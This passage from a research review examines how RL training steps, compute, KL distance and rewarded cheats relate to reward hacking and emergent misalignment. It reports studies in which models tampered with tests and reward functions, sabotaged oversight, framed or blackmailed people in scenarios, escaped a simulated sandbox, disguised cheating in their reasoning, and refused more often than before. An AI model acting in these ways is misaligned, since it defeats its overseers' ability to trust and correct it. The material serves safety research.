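and the peak moves to k times its old distance. Four stages would allow four times the distance, or 16 times the KL. Each stage would still cover only the original d\*, so the relevant dose would be the distance covered since the last change of grader. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

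### Why KL does not compare methods

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised a model. In their experiments, RL needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Best-of-n only chooses among answers sampled from the starting model, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. Each RL step starts from the result of the previous one, so the model can move much further from the starting model.

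More seriously, KL counts every change in output, whether or not it affects the reward. Suppose training makes a model open every answer with a stock phrase that it previously used 1% of the time. This harmless change alone adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the KL. If training also raises cheating from 0.1% to 1% of answers, that adds only about 0.014. A developer who watched total KL would miss the tenfold rise in cheating.

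KL may not transfer between model sizes either, even with the method held fixed. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes experiments with a variant of RLHF that encourages varied output instead of penalising distance from the starting model. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters showed severe overoptimisation at certain KL values, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached similar values without immediate collapse. In the 2022 experiments, by contrast, results for the two model sizes agreed. The lack of a penalty for distance from the starting model may explain some of the difference.

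The proxy score may be a better common scale. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, RL and best-of-n looked much more alike, although RL at first needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score and later reached a higher gold score. Developers already log the proxy score in every run. Its main weakness is that the researchers could not find a formula that predicted it well from distance.

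### Direct preference training and the amount of data

Some newer methods train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation still occurs with these methods, even without a separate grader to exploit. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using three direct methods and seven settings for how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset. As KL from the starting model grew, the share of comparisons the models won rose and then fell.

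The 2022 RL formula fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the RL formula did. The results support a hump-shaped curve but don't show which of these two formulas is right, and their predictions can differ a lot far beyond the peak.

In loosely constrained runs, most models' performance also peaked early, after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately and the largest was more resistant, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that model size had little effect. A likely reason for the difference is that direct methods use the language model as its own reward model, so making it larger also improves the reward model.

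Developers could not have located the peak from the usual training statistics. Within any one model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between win rate and either the training loss or how accurately the model told preferred from rejected answers. To find the peak, someone has to judge the outputs at several checkpoints.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the optimiser knows only the results of M comparisons between answers. With a KL budget of K, the average gain over the starting model can be at most

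σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K passes the logarithm, extra distance can't raise this limit, and the optimiser risks fitting the proxy's errors instead.

Because of the logarithm, adding data increases the useful KL budget only slowly. If p is 1, 600 comparisons support a KL of about 7 and 300,000 support about 13, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the budget.

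Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, optimised against it, and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, and a curve based on log M explained 99.0%. That difference is too small to clearly distinguish the two, but the square root of log M fitted better for the larger proxies. Curves proportional to M or to the square root of M fitted much worse.

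These experiments used best-of-n and a method that reweights a fixed set of sampled answers. Neither trains the language model, so the results don't justify using a KL of 13 as a limit for an RL run. In RL, much of the KL may come from changes unrelated to the reward.

### Behaviour over training steps

A gold reward model gives one overall score, which can hide a change in a particular behaviour. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) tested behaviours separately in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used language models to write large sets of test questions, then put the questions to models with different amounts of RLHF. Models with more RLHF expressed stronger political views, for instance on gun rights and immigration, and a stronger desire to avoid being shut down.

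This was early evidence that a safety-relevant answer can shift with the number of training steps. It is limited evidence about what a model would do, because the questions elicited stated views and preferences. It also can't show that steps are the right variable to track, since compute and usually distance from the starting model increase with them.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in simulated tasks, including traffic control, with rewards that differed from what the designers wanted. They varied training time and several aspects of capability, such as the size of the agent's network. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, once capability passed a certain level, the agent switched to a different strategy and the true reward dropped sharply.

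Such jumps are a problem for any smooth response curve, including those for overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues mention the abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues found, and they warn that their own formulas may no longer hold once models can deliberately manipulate a grader, which they considered their GPT-3-era models too weak to do. Today's models are far more capable, so the constants in those formulas are a poor basis for setting limits, even if the curves keep their general shape.

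### Curves for RL compute

For RL compute, the standard curve comes from Khatri and colleagues, whose forecast of a 100,000-GPU-hour run is the strongest evidence that compute predicts capability. They write the pass rate after compute C as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid/C)^B )

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

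If F is the share of the total gain made so far, this is the same as

F/(1 − F) = (C/C_mid)^B

The simple selection equation also has odds on the left, but here the odds grow by a fixed factor with every doubling of compute rather than with every additional step, which is much slower late in a run. For the large run, B was about 1.7, so the model would have made 50% of its total gain by C_mid, 76% by twice that compute, 91% by four times and 97% by eight times. If the response is accuracy, a thousand GPU-hours early in the run is therefore a very different dose from a thousand near the end.

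Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to data from most of the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. The S-shaped curve above predicted 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%.

More recent results suggest that no single curve is always right. Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Over the first 200 steps the two were often almost indistinguishable, and the early data gave little sign of which would fit better later. By step 350, the model trained only on mathematics followed the steadily rising curve more closely, while the model also trained on coding had levelled off.

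### Why equal compute can have unequal effects

All of these curves hold for a fixed training recipe. Khatri and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time and fitted a new curve for each version. The changes altered how fast a model improved, how far it could eventually go, or both:

| Change | Early progress per GPU-hour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping generation and learning, so chips wait less | Faster | About the same |
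| Larger batches | Slower | Higher |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower | Higher |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | No clear gain | 61% instead of 52% |
| A much larger model | Faster | Higher |

The larger model overtook the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. The arithmetic result is perhaps more worrying for anyone who wants to use compute as a dose, because few people would think to report one layer's number format. These effects also depend on one another. Once Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices, undoing any single one barely changed the ceiling, mostly within the 2-point margin they estimated from repeated runs.

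Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide a fixed budget. They measured compute in attempts:

attempts = problems per step × attempts per problem × steps

With 32 problems per step, a run that makes 8 attempts at each problem and takes 4,096 steps uses 1,048,576 attempts in total. A run that makes 128 attempts at each problem uses the same total in 256 steps, one-sixteenth as many.

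However, the steps would differ in size. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that training worked best when the learning rate grew with the square root of the total batch. Under that rule, the second run would have four times the learning rate, which only partly makes up for its fewer steps. In the simple selection equation, the effect on a trait depends on the learning rate summed over all steps, so the first run would apply four times as much selection for the same compute, provided the trait had the same reward advantage in both runs.

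Real runs also differ in what the model learns. Cheng, Xie and colleagues compared runs that used the same compute but made either 8 or 128 attempts per problem. On fairly easy problems, models trained with 8 attempts had more uneven results, mastering some problems but still failing to solve others at the end. The researchers attribute this to interference, in which learning from one problem undoes progress on another. On hard problems, 128 attempts helped the model solve a wider range, while 8 attempts made it more reliable on a smaller set. Two models trained with the same compute, and perhaps with similar average scores, could therefore behave quite differently.

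Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that as the compute budget grew, the best division of compute shifted toward more attempts per problem, up to a limit that was lower for hard problems. Khatri and colleagues saw almost no effect when they varied attempts per problem from 8 to 32 with the total batch fixed. The two results are compatible, since Cheng, Xie and colleagues tested a much wider range, up to 2,048 attempts.

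*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in agents that learn to play video games. For every tenfold increase in compute, the best batch size grew by a factor of about 2.5 in one game and 1.8 in the other. A developer who follows such a rule changes the batch size with the compute budget, so a comparison between a small and a large run mixes the effects of batch size and compute.

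The choice of response measure also affected how well Zheng and colleagues could predict the results of larger runs. Average reward per game did not extrapolate well. They then ranked the agents with Elo scores, as in chess, by checking which of two agents earned more in the same game situations. These scores rose steadily with the logarithm of compute and could be forecast up to 100 times further. A similar comparison might work for safety tests, for example by checking which of two checkpoints behaves worse on the same task, though nobody has shown this. Even with Elo scores, the best model size did not grow smoothly in one of the games, and Zheng and colleagues argue that predictable curves need not exist for every RL environment.

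Task length may be easier to correct for. According to *Elastic Horizon* (2026), Hilton and colleagues found in 2023 that a longer task horizon changed the coefficient of the compute curve but not its exponent. This means longer tasks need more compute by a constant factor, which a developer could correct for with one multiplier. Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that the correction is more complicated for language models, because room for longer reasoning both slowed early progress and raised the ceiling.

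The starting model can even reverse the direction of an effect. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems for the same number of steps. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. To see why, the researchers sorted Qwen's solutions by strategy and found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. They propose that RL favours strategies that work on the training problems and otherwise largely keeps the starting model's preferences. Performance on other tasks would then rise or fall depending on whether those tasks need the favoured strategies. If cheating or deception spreads in the same way, the same dose could increase it in one model and reduce it in another.

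### What each quantity can predict

Steps are a good way to place checkpoints along one run. With fixed settings and no KL penalty, they may track distance from the starting model closely enough that a developer can use either. Step counts from runs with different settings or environments are hard to compare.

RL compute is the best of the three for forecasting scores on problems like those in training, provided the recipe and starting model stay the same. This makes it useful for planning when to run safety tests, since a large predicted gain in capability is a reason to test again. Compute alone can't predict which behaviours will change. A fixed limit in GPU-hours would also allow more training as developers improve their recipes.

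Distance can show that a model has changed even when its score has not, and it is somewhat useful for predicting forgetting. For a fixed method and grader, it can also help locate the point at which more optimisation makes answers worse, but researchers found that point in experiments where they had a gold score for comparison. In an ordinary run, a developer would need trusted human or automated judgements at several checkpoints to estimate a and b, and those judgements would already show much of the decline. The fitted curve is therefore mainly useful for predicting how soon the decline will start in the next run with a similar set-up.

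The overoptimisation laws also apply to learned reward models, while much current RL uses programs that check answers or run tests. A program's flaws may be few and specific, so a model might gain nothing from them for a long time, then gain a great deal once it finds one. Researchers have since tracked cheating and related reasoning more directly, including in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3.

The equal-compute design of Cheng, Xie and colleagues would be a good way to separate the effect of steps from that of compute, but they measured only how well the models solved problems. Adding a test for cheating to the 8-attempt and 128-attempt runs would show whether cheating depends on the number of steps when compute is the same. A third run, with 128 attempts per problem and as many steps as the 8-attempt run, would use 16 times the compute of that run and show how the extra attempts affect cheating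 when the number of steps is the same.

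## Experiments on what is rewarded

Two training runs can have the same number of steps and differ only in what their graders reward. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compares two such runs of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family, both on the same programming tasks. In one run, a weak grader did not detect when the model altered the unit tests (short programs that check whether code works), and by the end of training the model cheated about 80% of the time. In the other run, which had a stricter grader, the model tried to cheat close to 0% of the time at the same step.

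The researchers then tested both copies on other tasks. They measured tool deception by asking questions that required a tool the model couldn't use and counting how often it confidently answered anyway. They measured oversight sabotage by giving the model a goal, such as making a system more efficient, that it could advance by removing safety checks. During RL, the rates of tool deception and oversight sabotage rose in the copy that learned to cheat and fell in the other.

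A developer therefore cannot predict even the direction of change from step count alone. Deception declined over training in the strictly graded copy, so someone who saw only that result would expect more training to reduce it further. In the other copy, deception rose over the same steps and tasks. This fits the selection model, in which the direction depends on the mix of rewards.

The comparison covers only one run per grader, and the change was fairly narrow. Both copies scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which uses 44 prompts to check for malicious intent or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. The cheating copy was also not clearly more likely to make up facts about events after its training data ended.

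Rewarding bad answers directly had a broader effect. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance. These models did worse on the main test as training went on, and a version without safety training did worse than the standard one. Later checkpoints were less coherent, so the researchers reported results from the last checkpoint that still gave mostly coherent answers.

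### Counting rewarded cheats

The o3-mini comparison has only two doses of rewarded cheating, a large one and almost none. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, varied the dose more finely and proposed a unit for it. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a second language model as the grader. Such graders sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. Before RL, the researchers measured how often the model produced each of 14 patterns of this kind and how often the grader accepted it. From these they calculated the exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded cheats per step:

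exposure = attempts per step × share of attempts that use the cheat × share of those that the grader accepts

Each step had 256 attempts. If the model uses one cheat in 2% of attempts and the grader accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is about 3.1. If the model uses another cheat in 0.5% of attempts and the grader accepts it 90% of the time, the exposure is about 1.2. The second cheat exploits the bigger flaw in the grader, but the model should learn the first one sooner.

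The original model almost never produced any of the patterns (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues first mixed them into fine-tuning data, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. In 12 of the 36 main runs, at least one pattern spread during RL, and the first to spread was always the one with the highest exposure. The grader's acceptance rate alone predicted the first pattern to spread in only 6 of those 12 runs. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread in the main runs.

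Exposure also predicted when a pattern would spread. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps this took, and by then the pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. Although that range is wide, the result suggests that the running total of rewarded cheats is a better dose than the number of steps. The researchers then recorded predictions before six further runs with only two patterns each. In all six, they correctly predicted which pattern would spread first, and it spread within the predicted window, though before the midpoint.

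Some rewards had more effect than others. Cheats spread only on hard problems, where an accepted cheat was often the only success in its group of eight attempts. Early in training, the more easily fooled graders accepted about a fifth of attempts on hard problems and about two thirds on easy ones. Under GRPO, an accepted attempt therefore got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. A score that weighted each pattern by its expected advantage predicted slightly better than the simple count, which is close to what would be expected from the selection equation.

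These results call for caution because the model was small and the researchers had planted the cheats themselves, so they knew what to look for. The evidence that a larger planted dose led to more exploitation was only borderline (p = 0.056). Exposure at the start predicted only the first cheat to spread. In several runs, a different cheat that the grader accepted more often took over later, so a developer would have to keep measuring during training.

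### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Cheating on a mathematics problem is minor in itself, but developers worry that a model rewarded for it will also misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tracked both the cheating and the wider misbehaviour through the same runs.

They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 24 steps on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt hinted at ways to pass by cheating, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They trained other copies on a version of the environment without the flaws. The misalignment score averaged ten measures, eight from conversations with an automated auditor and two from set scenarios. In one scenario, the model learned that its operators were about to install a system that could detect misalignment, and it had information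 it could use to stop them by blackmail. In the other, it could frame a human colleague for a violation to expand its own role.

Misalignment rose when cheating increased sharply. It did not rise in runs that trained for the same number of steps but never learned to cheat. The runs that did learn were cheating almost 100% of the time by the last checkpoint. Once almost every attempt earns the same reward, the model nearly stops changing. In one set of runs, misalignment stayed flat from that point until the end of training. A run that starts cheating at step 8 and one that starts at step 16 could therefore have received about the same dose by step 24.

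The same amount of cheating can also have very different effects. In some runs, Jose and Stastny added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. These models learned to cheat but ended up about as aligned as models that had not. In other runs, they first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described reward hacking more favourably, but once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than cheating models trained without the documents, with final scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Counting rewarded cheats would not reveal these differences, so developers should also record whether the prompt forbade or permitted the cheating.

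### Why experiments on open models disagree

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported emergent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat in the company's training environments. Outsiders could not check this finding directly without access to those models and environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce it with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI.

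The researchers used two models from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters. They trained the models on hard programming-contest problems in an environment with three known ways to cheat. In one setting, they described the cheats in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the model on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents about the cheats and gave no hints in the prompt.

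With hints, all four models learned to cheat at most settings. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did. Misalignment results were much less consistent. The table gives the share of misaligned responses, and for the setting with hints it includes only the runs with the worst misbehaviour.

| Model and setting | Average over all tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
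|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, hints, no KL penalty | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 7B, hints, KL penalty | 4.3% | 18% | 2% |
| Olmo 32B, hints, no KL penalty | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, hints, no KL penalty | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

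The two Olmo 7B runs with documents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a run, but one framed the colleague in 65% of trials and the other in 39%. A developer with only one run at each dose could easily mistake a difference this large for an effect of the dose. Most of the misalignment came from one or two scenarios, so the average depends heavily on which tests a developer includes.

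Golechha and colleagues compared these models with copies that received the same RL but could not cheat. For Olmo 32B with documents, the cheating models were significantly more misaligned. For Olmo 7B the evidence was weaker, because the copy that could not cheat had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. In another setting, with both documents and hints, GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned than its comparison models.

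The researchers tested every checkpoint of only one run, an Olmo 7B model with documents. For each of the others, they chose a single checkpoint just after cheating peaked. This is a sensible way to compare runs that learn at different speeds, but it can't show whether misalignment would have kept rising. Cheating also did not always increase steadily. In several long runs, the model learned to cheat, its reward collapsed to near zero, and it then learned to cheat again, while the number of training steps kept rising.

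Models learned to cheat more slowly under a higher penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, and they often described an honest attempt in their reasoning and then submitted code that cheated. A follow-up by UK AISI in June 2026 found the same effect across three seeds of Olmo 32B. Models whose reasoning matched their cheating also had about three times the misalignment rate of those whose reasoning did not. The researchers suggest a model that reasons about a cheat internalises the behaviour more deeply than one that has memorised a trick. This is still a guess, and the table's two Olmo 7B runs with hints had almost the same average misalignment with and without the penalty.

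Another group left out both the documents and the hints. They trained Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese open model, and GPT-OSS 120B on many kinds of exploitable coding tasks and let the models discover the cheats through RL. Both learned to cheat and sometimes did so in unfamiliar environments, but they showed almost no misalignment on tests of character or in scenarios like those above. Telling the models during training that cheating was evil made no difference. Both did become misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour, so they were not immune.

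These experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Model | How it learned of the cheats | Training tasks | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Found them during RL | Programming tasks with a weak grader | More deception and sabotage, but 0% on the main test |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Hints in the prompt | 103 coding problems with incorrect tests | Clear rise |
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | Hints or synthetic documents | Contest problems with three cheats | Some rise, uneven across tests and runs |
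| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | Found them during RL | Many kinds of coding task | Almost none |

One plausible explanation is that documents and hints teach the model to see cheating as a single, named kind of bad behaviour, so learning to cheat carries over to other bad behaviour. A model that discovers cheats by itself may learn them only as useful coding tricks. The variety of cheats could also matter, but researchers disagree about whether it increases or reduces misalignment. Golechha and colleagues expect that more variety would prevent memorisation and increase misalignment, yet the experiment with the most varied tasks found the least misalignment. The choice of model probably matters too, since GPT-OSS 120B showed little misalignment in both groups' experiments.

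### Exploitable environments from real training

The difference between researchers' coding problems and the environments that companies use is harder to assess from outside. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained a model of the same class as its large Opus models on 80 of its real RL environments. Models had cheated in some of these environments during at least one earlier training run, and reviewers had found the others to be exploitable.

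The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to take harmful actions to get them. Anthropic tested it in simulations in which another language model produced the results of its actions. It broke out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked simulated systems belonging to the company and to third parties. It also tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

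This is the strongest evidence that rewarded cheating can make a capable model dangerous. It is less useful for drawing a dose curve, because Anthropic describes only one dose, 80 environments, and its post includes no rates of misbehaviour. The main comparison is with the model before the extra training, so the two models differ in the amount of RL as well as in what the graders rewarded. Training a third copy for just as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate these two effects. In the o3-mini experiment, Wang and colleagues' strict grader provided this control.

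Ordinary performance scores may not reveal how much cheating a run has rewarded. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) describes four "vulnerability games", each with a different loophole. Models could exploit these by behaving safely only in situations that resembled tests, copying text to do better on an automatic measure, overstating how sure they were of their answers, or altering an exposed score. They often learned to do so without any instruction, and in some cases their normal task scores held steady or improved. Some of the strategies transferred to other tasks to a limited extent. In several cases, they were harder to remove when learned through RL than when learned by imitating another model. Repairing an environment partway through training might therefore not undo the earlier dose.

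The share of exploitable tasks is also an incomplete measure. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, kept this share at one half and trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models advised simulated users, half of whom gave higher ratings to answers that encouraged a harmful choice or echoed their political views, though a model could also earn a high rating with a safe answer.

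Larger models exploited easily influenced users less when acting as a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when acting as a general chatbot giving advice (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72). Further experiments traced the reversal to details such as the model's assigned role and how openly the prompt signalled that a user was easy to influence. The same limit on the share of exploitable tasks would therefore correspond to different levels of exploitation depending on the task and model.

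### Rewarding good behaviour

Developers can also add tasks that reward the behaviour they want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They wrote synthetic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in settings ranging from health to engineering. They trained one model on RL data that was 5% these conversations and 95% standard data. They trained a comparison model with the same compute on standard data only.

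The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for good behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

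A further control shows that the reward caused the improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. A developer who tracked only the topics or the quantity of the training data would have recorded the same dose for both runs.

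According to the formula for the point where selection changes sign, a trait that the other tasks neither reward nor penalise needs no minimum share to spread, which may explain why 5% was enough. Honesty about medical uncertainty could be such a trait, since most programming tasks hardly affect it. Honesty about failed tests would spread less easily if many other environments rewarded cheating. The experiment compared only 0% with 5%, so it can't show whether 1% would have achieved most of the gain or 20% much more.

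Some of the gain came with more refusals, as the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusals don't explain the whole effect, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. The gain was smaller on evaluations that used real user data, averaging 3.6 points, which suggests the overall figure overstates the benefit in ordinary use.

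Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the improvement would persist when they prompted the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. The model with beneficial training responded just as well as the comparison model to a prompt that asked for careful medical advice, so it had not simply become harder to influence.

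In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08 in the model with beneficial training and by 0.36 in a model that had not yet been trained with RL. This comparison is weaker because the second model lacked the standard RL as well as the beneficial training. The researchers acknowledge that a large amount of RL of any kind might make existing behaviour harder to change.

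### Rewarding the steps instead of the result

The experiments so far mostly changed which results a grader accepted. A process reward is attractive because a model that cheats usually takes steps that an attentive grader would mark down. The early evidence came from mathematics, where Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome and process feedback on school-level word problems in 2022. The two led to similar rates of wrong answers, but models needed process feedback, or a reward model that imitated it, to reason correctly. The best model's reasoning was faulty in 3.4% of solutions with the right answer, down from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

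In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one reward model on human ratings of each step in a solution and another on final answers alone, then used each to choose among many solutions to hard problems. The step-based model chose a correct solution for 78% of problems and the outcome-based model for about 72%. The researchers did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not test whether RL would teach it to write better steps or just steps that the reward model scored highly.

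More recent results suggest that rewarding a step can change that step without stopping the cheating. In the follow-up by UK AISI, models earned 4 points for passing the tests, even by cheating. In one run, the researchers subtracted half a point when the written reasoning did not match what the code did. The reasoning became almost entirely faithful, but the model kept cheating. An openly described cheat still earned 4 points, while a disguised one earned 3.5 and an honest attempt that failed the tests earned none of these points, so the penalty discouraged only the disguise.

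The example also shows how the mix of outcome and process reward can change during a run even if the reward weights stay the same. Early on, some attempts pass the tests and others fail, so the 4 points for passing account for most of the variation in reward. Once nearly every attempt passes by cheating, that variation disappears and the half-point penalty accounts for most of what is left. The process share, measured by variation within groups, would then rise from small to dominant.

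A model can also learn to exploit the process reward itself. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview learned to satisfy a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats, which was one reason the company rolled back three days of training.

Rewards can also make a model's written reasoning less informative, which matters because developers often read that reasoning to find out whether the model is cheating. Training against a monitor that reads the reasoning can teach a model to hide bad behaviour, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that rewards on the output alone can have a similar effect. If this happens, a falling rate of visible cheating could mean either that the model cheats less or that it describes its cheating less often. To tell which, developers would need to check the model's actions, for example by comparing the submitted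 code with the original tests.

### When the actual mix differs from the plan

All of these measures depend on developers knowing what they are rewarding, and sometimes developers don't. Anthropic tries to keep its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), out of the reward. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's episodes, most of them near the end of training.

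Anthropic traced the leak to several misconfigurations in its training software. During a freeze on environment changes in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A developer who calculated the dose from the planned mix would have recorded no reward on reasoning and underestimated how much cheating was rewarded.

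Checking a random sample of what the graders receive would catch the larger errors. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 will include at least one affected episode more than 99.9% of the time. If only 0.01% are affected, a sample of that size will include one about 1% of the time. For rare errors, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that changes only the written reasoning in a stored attempt and checks whether the reward changes.

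## Experiments on environment diversity and episode horizon

A model can learn the wrong goal even with a flawless grader, because several goals may earn the same reward on the training tasks. For example, if a coin is always at the right-hand end of a game level, an agent rewarded for collecting it may learn to run right instead. More varied training could remove such coincidences, and the first careful test of this idea used that game.

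### The CoinRun curve

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts on the left and earns 10 points for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal.

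They then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. They counted how often each agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and separately how often it died or got stuck. Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the first kind of failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

The 0% end of the curve needs a baseline, because an agent running right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, an agent trained without randomly placed coins collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in about 55.5%. The agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

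The number of levels was a poor dose variable here. The agent learned about the coin from variation in the coin's position, not from the 100,000 different level layouts. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them everywhere. But the amount of variation needed differs between games. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the corner of a maze, it kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

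Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a condition under which a small share of varied levels may not be enough. Let α be the share of levels on which pursuing the wrong goal costs reward, and let reward on each level run from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most α on average. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so suppose it stops somewhere within ε of the best average reward. If

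α ≤ ε

an agent with the wrong goal can still count as fully trained. With ε at 0.03, having 2% of such levels doesn't rule out the wrong goal. Having 5% does, provided the wrong goal loses more than 60% of the reward on them. The theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible, not that it is likely. It also implies that diversity and training time interact, since longer training should lower ε and make the same 2% more effective.

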